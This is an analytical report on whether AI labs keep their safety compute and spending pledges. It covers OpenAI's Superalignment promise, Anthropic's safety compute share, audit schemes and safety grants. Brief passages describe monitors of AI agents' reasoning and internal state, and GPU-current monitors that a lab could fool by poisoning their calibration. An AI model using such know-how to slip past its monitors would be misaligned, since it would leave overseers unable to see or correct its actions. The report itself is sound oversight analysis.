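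Most of these people had left or were unhappy, and unhappy people are more likely to talk to a journalist. But those who had left also took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never done so and was removing the clause. The sources agreed on the main point, and together with Leike's public statement, this makes it hard to believe that the team had all the compute it could use. The size of the shortfall is much less clear, because Kahn's sources did not say how many chips the team had requested or received.

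In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI put the team's actual allocation at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. OpenAI disputes the claim about the hardware. The hardware's age matters because older chips do less work per hour, so the team's share of computing power would be smaller than its share of chips. If the team had 2% of OpenAI's chips and each did a third as much work as the company's other chips, it would have had less than 1% of the computing power.

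### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. They asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what the actual percentage was. Senator Brian Schatz's office published the letter.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was still upholding the commitment, NDTV reported. Kwon described it as a promise to give AI safety, over "a multi-year period", at least 20% of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023. He added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving one.

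The reply differs from the announcement in three ways. The period is an unspecified number of years instead of four, and the purpose is AI safety instead of superintelligence alignment. The Superalignment team, the main recipient on all but the strictest reading of the announcement, is now one possible recipient among many. In his own version, a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". He left out the words that limited the pledge to compute already secured, so a reader could take it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had in 2024.

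OpenAI is right that it never reserved all the compute for one team, and both the original announcement and Leike's comments in 2023 support this. But they don't support the wider claim that any safety work counts. In the announcement, OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation and bias as "in addition to" the new team's work. Leike made the same distinction when AXRP's host asked him what had happened to the part of the old alignment team that worked on existing products. He said it had grown into a large project spread across OpenAI, with probably more than a hundred people and perhaps hundreds. Much of it used human feedback to turn ChatGPT into a good product. If that project counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet its pledge with work it would have done anyway.

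Closing the team is easier to defend than reinterpreting the pledge. OpenAI said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Several safety experts told The Information that separating them might have been a mistake, partly because it can set "us" against "them". Leike also saw value in working closely with other teams, and told AXRP that a main reason to work at OpenAI was to find out, with their help, whether the research was useful on real models. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for a "very tight feedback loop" and put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

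The Information still doubted that OpenAI would give safety enough priority. The new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman, who also sat with three other existing directors on the new committee that would advise the board on safety. The change also made the compute harder to track. A separate team has a budget that someone can compare with the pledge, but once its members share projects with colleagues who are improving the same models, OpenAI employees have to decide how much of each project counts as alignment.

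### How much was a fifth?

Figures OpenAI has since published show how quickly a fixed amount of compute shrinks as a share of the total. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), measures the company's compute by the electrical power it draws, in gigawatts (GW). OpenAI had 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Friar gives no figure for 2026.

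As an illustration, the table compares three possible schedules for the pledge. It sets OpenAI's 2023 compute at 100 units and assumes that the pledge referred to those units and that total compute triples again in 2026. Each calendar year stands for one year of the pledge.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 950 | 2,850 |
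| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

On the first schedule, which is the most generous reading of "secured to date", safety would have had a fifth of OpenAI's compute for one year and less than a hundredth by the fourth. In the last row, the "bulk" of the commitment arrives when it is half a per cent of OpenAI's total compute. Delay makes this kind of promise easier to keep, because the company can wait until the promised chips are a small and old part of what it owns. Delay may also suit the research, as Leike's schedule implied, so outsiders can't easily judge the company's motive.

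Over the table's four years, the largest reading of the pledge gives 42 times as much compute as the smallest. OpenAI's total is 4,200 units, each running for one year. Someone who assumed that the pledged fifth would grow with the company would have expected 840. Twenty units a year comes to 80, or 1.9% of the total, and five a year comes to 20, or 0.5%.

The starting stock was probably larger than assumed, because "secured" included purchase orders as well as the compute running in 2023. If OpenAI had already ordered everything it would use in 2024, the stock was 0.6 GW and a fifth of it was 60 units, not 20. The standing commitment would then have been 20% of the total in 2024, 6.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in 2026. Measuring compute in gigawatts creates an error in the other direction. Newer chips generally do more work for the same power, so the share held by a fixed set of 2023 chips falls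 faster than the table shows. The totals also include the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of research compute alone would be higher.

Friar's figures also give a rough estimate of what the promise would have cost. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. At that rate, a fifth of its 2023 compute corresponded to about $400 million of revenue a year. This is an average across the whole company, so taking chips from a research project would not have immediately reduced sales by that much. But Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and believes that more of it in those years would have brought in customers faster. Every chip that the Superalignment team requested had an obvious commercial use, and the managers who refused the requests presumably knew this.

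### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

If OpenAI pledged to give the Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, available from the start, it broke the pledge, unless all six of Kahn's sources were wrong. It also broke the pledge if it meant a fifth of all its compute, but that is not what the company wrote.

Whether the team got five units a year is less clear than the press coverage suggests. Kahn's sources said that the team never had "anything close to 20%", which does not rule out 5%. The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% would rule out five units if it refers to the July 2023 stock, because the team would then have had only one or two. If it refers to everything OpenAI was running in 2024, the team had between three and six, so it could have been at or near five units a year and still have had flex requests turned down. By 2026, 2% of the assumed total would be 57 units,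 nearly three times what even the 20-unit schedule requires. A percentage therefore can't show whether OpenAI kept its pledge unless we know the date and the total it refers to.

A plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year would justify the low allocation in the first, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months. After that, OpenAI could keep its promise only by giving the compute to other people working on superintelligence alignment, which the original wording allows. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal commitment, and easily at its present size. If it had spent nothing on superintelligence alignment so far and provided all 20 units in the final year, it would use 0.7% of the assumed total. OpenAI may already have done more than this, but it has not published the figures needed to check.

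If all safety work counts, OpenAI has very probably kept the promise. Training assistants to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers on their traffic both use compute, and the threshold in 2025 was only 2.1% of the total even on the 20-unit schedule. But the pledge was supposed to show that OpenAI would put compute into research on a problem it did not yet have, even if its products suffered. Counting all safety work makes the pledge almost useless as evidence of this, because much of that work helps sell the products.

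OpenAI appears to have failed to do what it had led its own researchers and the public to expect, though nobody outside the company can say whether it will have met the literal terms of the pledge by July 2027. The refused requests are the more informative evidence, because they show that for some projects OpenAI's managers preferred to use the chips elsewhere even after a public promise. Without the size of those requests, we can't tell how much compute OpenAI was willing to give to alignment.

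### What a checkable pledge would specify

OpenAI could have prevented most of the dispute with a few more sentences in July 2023. It could have stated its stock of compute in chip-hours, converted to a standard chip so that old hardware counted for less, and said whether the number included orders not yet delivered. If it considered the total a trade secret, it could have given it to an auditor and published only the share. It would also have had to choose between promising a fixed amount and promising a percentage of a total that grows with the company. Both are reasonable promises, but the amounts soon differ by a factor of ten or more.

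The schedule needed a minimum for each year or quarter. Under a strict quota, researchers may waste chips just to use them up, and Leike was worried about squandering compute. OpenAI could have avoided this by promising to make the compute available and letting the team save what it didn't need. It would then have to report how much compute the researchers requested, received and used, because a published total alone would not show why use was low. Low use would suggest that the team lacked projects ready to run at scale if no requests had been refused, or that management had other priorities if many had.

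The pledge also needed a definition of the work that counted toward it. The announcement provided most of one by distinguishing the alignment of superintelligence from the safety of current products. OpenAI could have added a rule for work that served both purposes, for instance that training a model for release never counts, or counts only up to a stated limit. It also needed to say what would happen to the compute if the team closed, though that may have seemed unlikely at the time.

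Finally, someone other than the research managers competing for the same chips would have to check the records. Leike told AXRP that an audit of whether a model is aligned must be independent of the lab, because it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe. The same reasoning applies to an audit of compute. Anthropic has since published figures on how it divides its compute, which is more than OpenAI gave the senators. However, reporting a share does not commit a company to maintaining it.

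## Measuring the share of compute that goes to safety

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research. In the part of that R&D that AI drove, safety's share was about 12%. Both figures appear in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the disclosure by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

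Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to slow down together. Labs that agreed would need a way to check on one another. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Compute is easier to check because chips draw power and someone has to buy or rent them, whereas it is very hard to verify how much of a researcher's week went to safety.

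### One week in July

The 6% is safety's share of Anthropic's R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

In the disclosure that gave the 12% figure, Anthropic also estimated how much of its R&D is done by its own model, Claude. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. That is a share of the work rather than of compute, so a task that uses one chip counts about as much as a task that uses a thousand.

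Safety received 6% of the week's R&D compute and 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. Assuming AI-driven R&D is a subset of all R&D, it used at most about half of the total, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% that safety received overall. If AI-driven R&D used 25 of every 100 units of compute, for example, safety received 3 of those 25 and another 3 of the remaining 75, or 4%. Safety's share is likely higher in AI-driven R&D because the largest training runs use many chips, do little for safety and fall mostly outside the AI-driven part.

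In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and note that existing data may not show this. Anthropic's 12% figure, the share of its AI-driven R&D compute that went to safety, offers limited evidence. Safety's share was larger in AI-driven work than elsewhere, but other R&D received about seven times as much of the AI-driven compute. The same amount of compute also may not produce the same amount of progress in safety as in capabilities.

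Data from a single week cannot show a trend, and the week may not be typical. Suppose a lab's safety teams use 6 units of compute every week. Their share of R&D compute is 6% in a week when the whole lab uses 100 units, but 10% in a week when a large training run has stopped and the lab uses 60. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing such data, which would help. Anthropic also took these first measurements itself, although it plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor them in future.

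### Work that could count either way

Anthropic calls its compute shares conservative because it did not count work that advances both safety and capabilities as safety research, and because it left out the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers, the smaller models that check for misuse.

How a lab counts dual-purpose work can change its reported safety share more than errors in its logs do. Suppose that out of 100 units of R&D compute, 6 go to work that only improves safety, 14 to work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 80 to work that only improves capabilities. The safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 20% if all the mixed work counts as safety, and 13% if the lab splits it evenly. A lab could honestly report any of these figures, and one under pressure might prefer a broad definition. In its reply to the senators about its 20% pledge, for example, OpenAI extended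 the pledge to safety efforts across the company.

Anthropic's rule is better for estimating willingness to pay because it leaves out work the company would have funded anyway to improve its product. But it can also leave out too much. Suppose a team chooses a training method because it produces a model that is easier to supervise, even though it uses 30% more compute. The extra 30% is used for safety, but the rule assigns none of it to safety because the run also makes the model more capable. Measuring the extra compute would require estimating how much the other method would have used, since chip-hour logs only cover runs that took place.

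Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, arrive at a similar rule for a different purpose. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that labs spend on capabilities. Their main worry is that labs will relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than leave useful capabilities work uncounted. Counting everything a lab does as capabilities would be the hardest definition to game, but they reject it because they want labs to be free to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because giving customers access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

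*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that accounting standards should leave few openings for gaming without discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk. These aims conflict when work serves both safety and capabilities. If a lab may use only so much compute on capabilities, and the strict rule counts training a model to be honest towards that limit, the lab has a reason to do less of it. Anthropic faced no such limit in July, so the strict rule's only disadvantage for it was a lower published number.

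The case for leaving out classifiers is that they run whenever customers use the product, so they grow with sales and have little to do with how a lab divides its research. But a less careful company could avoid this expense. Labs would also need a common rule for counting the monitoring of their own AI agents. One of Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, while another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for review. This monitoring takes compute and protects the company's research systems as well as its customers.

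### What other labs have published

OpenAI says the safety monitoring it expanded in August 2026 uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a trained model. The monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes before it acts and looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal state. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), it covers all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and all use of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said it would not pass the expense on to customers.

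Monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the inference it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, and it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. Monitoring would take another 2 units of every 100 OpenAI uses if the monitored inference took up 10 of them, and another 10 if it took up 50. OpenAI did not say what share of its compute goes to monitored inference. Even with that share, the comparison would be between monitoring models and research into making them safer.

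OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out 11 days before Anthropic's disclosure, instead covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, how much code they contribute and how many experiments they run. OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but whether it does safety research will depend on the work and chips OpenAI gives it.

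For some labs, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined, but says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that it is not sure how much of Google DeepMind's compute and research supports Google's ordinary business. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals should include the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run those labs' models for cloud customers. In December 2026, Ritchie was still urging companies, in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, to publish how much compute they had used to train each model, a far simpler figure than a safety share. Anthropic says that labs need common methods and independent checks before anyone can compare the labs.

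### From chip logs to an audited share

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose verified compute allocation disclosures, mainly to let outsiders check whether a lab that says it is slowing down has really moved chips away from capabilities. The same records would also show what share of the lab's compute goes to safety.

First, the company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The entry for an R&D job also lists its code and datasets, with links to any jobs or agents it started, so an auditor could follow a researcher's agent to the experiments it launched. For customer traffic, the log includes the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trained on that text. The entry for a monitoring job links to the work it monitors.

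Next, the company converts all its chip-hours into one unit, such as the equivalent of an hour on Nvidia's H100. Otherwise a lab could give its safety teams old hardware and count each hour on it as equal to an hour on a newer chip. Setting the conversion ratios takes some judgement, because one chip may be much faster than another at some jobs and only slightly faster at others. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

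AI systems and human reviewers then classify the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training more capable models, and running models internally in support of such work. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities compute is hard to define precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a lab can't advance capabilities much with compute that falls outside the definition.

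The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips that are down, and chips in new racks not yet in use. Leaving out idle chips would make every other share look larger than it is. The estimate also helps an auditor reconcile the logged hours with the number of chips the company has.

Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks or so. It would give the shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random so that a project using twice the compute is twice as likely to appear. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). If they used 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Readers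 would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

The disclosure should appear where false statements have consequences. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move the disclosure into financial filings or a regulation with real penalties.

In the last step, an independent auditor checks the result, but the auditor may not be able to show the public much of the evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, faced this limit in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Developers could easily object to publishing project descriptions and chip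 counts for the same reason. Readers of a compute disclosure might then have to take the auditor's word for much of it.

### How a company could misstate the result

Dean and Larsen worry most that companies could get around the scheme by using compute that is not in their accounts or by labelling capabilities work as something else. Neither requires anyone to lie. If a manager has to keep capabilities compute low, project leaders will soon learn to describe their experiments as safety work, and many of them will believe it. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each disclosure that they are doing neither. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them, but Dean and Larsen expect chief executives to check the numbers carefully if they face penalties for a false disclosure.

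Unaccounted-for compute would also undermine most other limits. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab can get around nearly any restriction on AI research, including a delay in using a new model internally, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

Some customer traffic is also hard to check. Under some customers' agreements, the lab keeps no copy of their conversations, so the log would contain the account and the amount of text but no transcript. An auditor might then struggle to tell a real customer from the lab's own researchers using an outside account.

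Physical measurements could catch some false entries without relying on the company's records. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training models or running inference. A monitor that had learned only idle and inference patterns flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

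A lab that listed a training run as idle time or customer traffic would have trouble getting past such a monitor, unless it had secretly trained models while the monitor was being trained to recognise permitted work. Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss later training without any sign of a fault. These measurements would be much less useful for estimating the share of compute that goes to safety. They might show that a chip is training a model, but whether the training counts as safety depends on its purpose. Much capabilities research also consists of running models, as when coding agents write software or a model practises tasks during training.

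Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since labs would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even with that incentive. In the blog version of the proposal, they add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

An error of 6% would be tolerable for checking a slowdown, because capabilities fall from 66% of a lab's compute to 20% in the paper's example, a much larger change. The same error could be far too large for measuring a safety share. If the 6% refers to a lab's total compute, it is bigger than the entire 4% that the example gives to R&D outside capabilities, so a lab could report twice its real safety research and stay within the margin.

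### One disclosure, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen's example describes an imaginary lab before any slowdown. Capabilities R&D uses 64% of its compute, other R&D 4% and safeguard classifiers 4%. Serving customers takes 19%, with 2% more for customer traffic that the company later trains on, and the remaining 7% is idle. Suppose for now that all the "non-capabilities R&D" is safety research. The lab could then publish any of three figures:

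| What counts as safety | Out of what total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D (4 units) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D (4) | All R&D compute (68) | 6% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |

The middle row uses the same kind of total as Anthropic's 6%. If Anthropic divided its compute as this lab does, its safety research would be about 4% of all its compute, and counting its classifiers might double that share. We can't tell from the 6% alone whether Anthropic divides its compute this way.

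The three shares can move in different directions. If the lab's customers double their use of its models, the classifiers have twice as much traffic to check, and total compute rises to 125 units. Safety research is still 6% of R&D compute, but it falls from 4% to 3.2% of all compute. With classifiers included, safety's share of all compute rises from 8% to 9.6%. Depending on which share it uses, the lab could report a fall, a rise or no change, although its researchers' work has stayed the same.

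In the version of the example with a slowdown, non-capabilities R&D grows from 4% of all compute to 11%, and capabilities R&D shrinks to 19%. The non-capabilities share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 37%, about a sixfold increase. Non-capabilities compute itself grows only 2.75 times. The rest of the increase in share comes from total R&D shrinking from 68% of all compute to 30%. The source of new safety compute also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capabilities research.

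"Non-capabilities" is also a wider category than safety. Dean and Larsen define it as R&D with minimal side effects on capabilities, which could include a redesigned app or a billing system. Westover and Sheffield list "narrow product development" beside "narrow safety activities" among the work they would exclude from capabilities. If half of the lab's 4 units went to such products, its safety research would be 2% of all compute and 3% of R&D compute. The category also leaves out dual-purpose safety work, so it could overstate or understate the safety share. Measuring that share under this scheme would require separate figures for safety research and mixed work.

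### Growing labs and cheap experiments

A lab can double its safety compute in a year and still report a falling share. If the imaginary lab's R&D compute triples from 68 units to 204 while its safety research grows from 4 units to 8, the safety share drops from 6% to 4%. Tripling is realistic, since OpenAI's total compute grew about that fast each year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. When a lab's compute triples every year, its safety team has to find good uses for three times as much compute each year to keep a constant share, and it may run short of ideas or people first.

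Much safety research does not need many chips. Anthropic gives this as a reason not to treat the share of its compute that goes to safety as a measure of its whole safety effort. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, each agent needed only one chip for its training runs. A researcher who spends a month reading model transcripts, or working out how a test could mislead, may use almost no compute. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips however few people work on it, so safety can have a much smaller share of compute than of research staff without being neglected.

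Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible when they define capabilities. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but anyone who did the same when interpreting the share of compute that goes to safety would ignore some of the most important research.

Other safety research needs a lot of compute. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only way to find out may be to repeat the experiment at close to full size. The Superalignment team's planned automated researcher would have needed many chips too. A safety team might therefore need only 2% of a lab's R&D compute for most of the year and then 15% for a month. An annual average wouldn't show whether the team got the extra compute that month, which is a reason to publish how much compute safety teams asked for as well as how much they used.

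## Money: safety budgets, grants and charitable pledges

American accounting rules only require companies to report their research and development spending as a whole. They have no category for AI safety, so a company's accounts don't have to show what it spends in total on safety work, including staff and chips.

### What the accounts show

OpenAI is a private company, and it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. It had not yet publicly disclosed how much money it was making (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked audited accounts, which the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The table gives the main figures, in billions of dollars, from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

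| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |

OpenAI's accounts have no line for safety, and its safety spending probably falls under at least three other lines. An alignment researcher's salary would normally count as R&D, while the chips that run safeguard classifiers may well fall under cost of revenue. Lawyers and policy staff are usually a general expense. Even a full breakdown of R&D would therefore leave out part of the safety spending.

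The accounts still provide an R&D total to compare safety spending with. OpenAI's R&D spending grew about two and a half times in a year, so a safety budget that only doubled would have shrunk as a share of it. Of the $19.18 billion spent on R&D, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely for training models. If so, more than half of the R&D budget went on one supplier's chips, and deciding who gets those chips involves far more money than deciding whether to hire another ten researchers.

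The figures for 2026 are less detailed. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent $12.1 billion on R&D and cost of revenue combined in the first quarter. That is 1.8 times the quarterly average for 2025, but it doesn't separate the cost of developing models from the cost of serving them. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, which also delays the public accounts that a listing would require.

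On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. Reuters had seen a draft a month earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The article gives no figure for safety spending.

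The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty that bears on safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty doesn't set a safety budget, so a board could satisfy it whether the company spent 2% or 20% of its R&D budget on safety.

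In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, thought Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", along with the danger itself, to sound like a normal company. If he is right about the motive, the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety. A company has reason to understate such sacrifices to investors in particular. OpenAI had reason to overstate its own when it replied to the senators.

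American non-profits must describe their main activities in a public annual tax return. The New Yorker investigation of April 2026 found that OpenAI had dropped safety from the activities it listed. This suggests that OpenAI chose not to emphasize safety publicly, but it is weak evidence about its safety budget. The description doesn't show how much was spent, and the return covers the non-profit, while the company beneath it employs most of the researchers and rents the chips.

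### Building an estimate from staff and compute

Without a published figure, an outsider can estimate a lab's yearly safety spending by adding two products:

- the number of safety staff, times the full cost of employing one of them;
- the lab's spending on compute, times the fraction that goes to R&D, times safety's share of R&D compute.

Anthropic is the best candidate because it has published a figure for the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety. According to *AI*, a newsletter article on the company's prospectus (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. That is about $5.6 billion for the quarter, or $22.3 billion a year at the same rate.

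If half of this spending goes to R&D and half to serving customers, and the 6% safety share from one week in July holds all year, safety compute costs about $670 million a year. Staff add $100 million, assuming 100 people at $1 million each, for a total of about $770 million. The $1 million is a guess that covers salary, shares, benefits, office space and managers' time. The figure of 100 people lies between the 40 technical researchers in the 2025 field count and the roughly 170 people that Olson's column seems to imply for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

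Each of these numbers could be badly wrong. The table shows how much the total changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of R&D compute | 4% | 6% | 9% | $550 million to $1.1 billion |
| R&D's share of compute spending | 30% | 50% | 70% | $500 million to $1.04 billion |
| Full cost per head | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million | $720 million to $870 million |
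| Safety staff | 40 | 100 | 170 | $710 million to $840 million |

The total is about $290 million if every input is at its low value and $1.74 billion if every input is at its high value. The four inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion.

The two assumptions about compute affect the estimate much more than the two about staff. Doubling the number of safety researchers adds $100 million, while raising safety's share of compute from 6% to 9% adds more than $330 million. Outsiders also find the compute assumptions harder to check.

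The table leaves out a larger uncertainty, which is what counts as safety work. The 6% share excludes dual-purpose work. If a broader definition raised the share to 20%, as in the earlier example, safety compute would cost $2.2 billion and the total would be $2.3 billion, far above the top of the range. Including safeguard classifiers would add more. Better data on chips or salaries would not resolve this uncertainty.

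The estimate values chips at what Anthropic pays for them, not at what they could have earned. If half of Anthropic's compute served customers in the second quarter, each dollar spent on that half brought in about four dollars of revenue. At that rate, $670 million of safety compute could have earned about $2.8 billion. As with OpenAI's pledged chips, this figure is based on average revenue, and the true loss is surely smaller.

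Staff costs are hard to measure for a similar reason. Much of a researcher's pay at these companies is in shares, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion by late October. Two researchers hired on the same terms a few months apart could have cost the company very different amounts, depending on whether we value their shares at the grant date or today.

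The method gives a less certain estimate for OpenAI because nobody outside the company knows how much of its compute goes to safety. By the broadest count, OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, who would cost $200 million a year at the same rate per person. If safety received 1% of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D in 2025, the total would be about $310 million, or 1.6% of R&D. If it received 6%, as at Anthropic, the total would be $835 million, or 4.4%. Both totals are far below the third of R&D that some researchers have recommended, though the comparison depends on the same narrow definition.

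A lack of money does not seem to limit Anthropic's safety work. Parekh reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about five times the central estimate of its safety spending for that quarter. Anthropic could have doubled its safety spending and stayed in profit, though it is unclear whether it could have found the chips and people to do so.

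People can estimate worldwide spending on AI safety in much the same way, so such totals deserve suspicion until their source is known. The 2025 field count included about 1,100 people in technical safety and governance. At $150,000 each they would cost $165 million a year, and at $500,000 each, $550 million. Neither total includes compute, and by the estimate above, Anthropic alone may spend more than either. A total based on charitable grants would omit nearly everything the labs spend internally. Dividing any of these totals by the industry's spending on AI would produce a striking but poorly supported ratio.

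### What the labs have promised to outsiders

Grants are easier to see than internal budgets because companies announce them. They are also clearer evidence of willingness to pay for safety, because they give the company less of an advantage over its rivals. A grant to a university interpretability group, for example, mostly produces papers that rivals can read too. In return, the company gets goodwill and perhaps some future employees.

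In December 2023, five months after it announced the Superalignment team, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. Academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, so the $10 million should not all count as the company's own money.

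The AI Safety Fund also combines company money with donations from several philanthropists, including Schmidt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research, especially on better ways to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. All four companies contributed, and if they gave equal amounts, each gave at most about $2.5 million.

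In February 2026 OpenAI made a third pledge, this time of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the fund, and other governments, companies and charities contribute to it. Here an outside organisation chooses the projects, so OpenAI cannot steer the money towards questions that suit it.

These sums are tiny compared with OpenAI's R&D spending. In 2024, the company spent $10 million on R&D about every eleven hours. Its contribution to the Alignment Project equals 0.04% of its R&D spending for 2025, or three and a half hours' worth. Even if we credit OpenAI with all the money in the three programmes, including what Schmidt and the other companies gave, the total is about $28 million, or 0.1% of its R&D spending over those two years.

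The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect. Frontier labs' R&D budgets go largely to chips, whereas $10 million can pay for many doctoral students, and in 2023 there may not have been enough capable groups to make good use of a hundred times as much. Outside grants are also only a small part of what OpenAI spends on safety. By the rough estimate for 2025, its internal safety spending was 40 to 110 times its contribution to the Alignment Project. But OpenAI could have raised these grants tenfold without visibly affecting its accounts, so they establish only a very low minimum for what it would be willing to pay.

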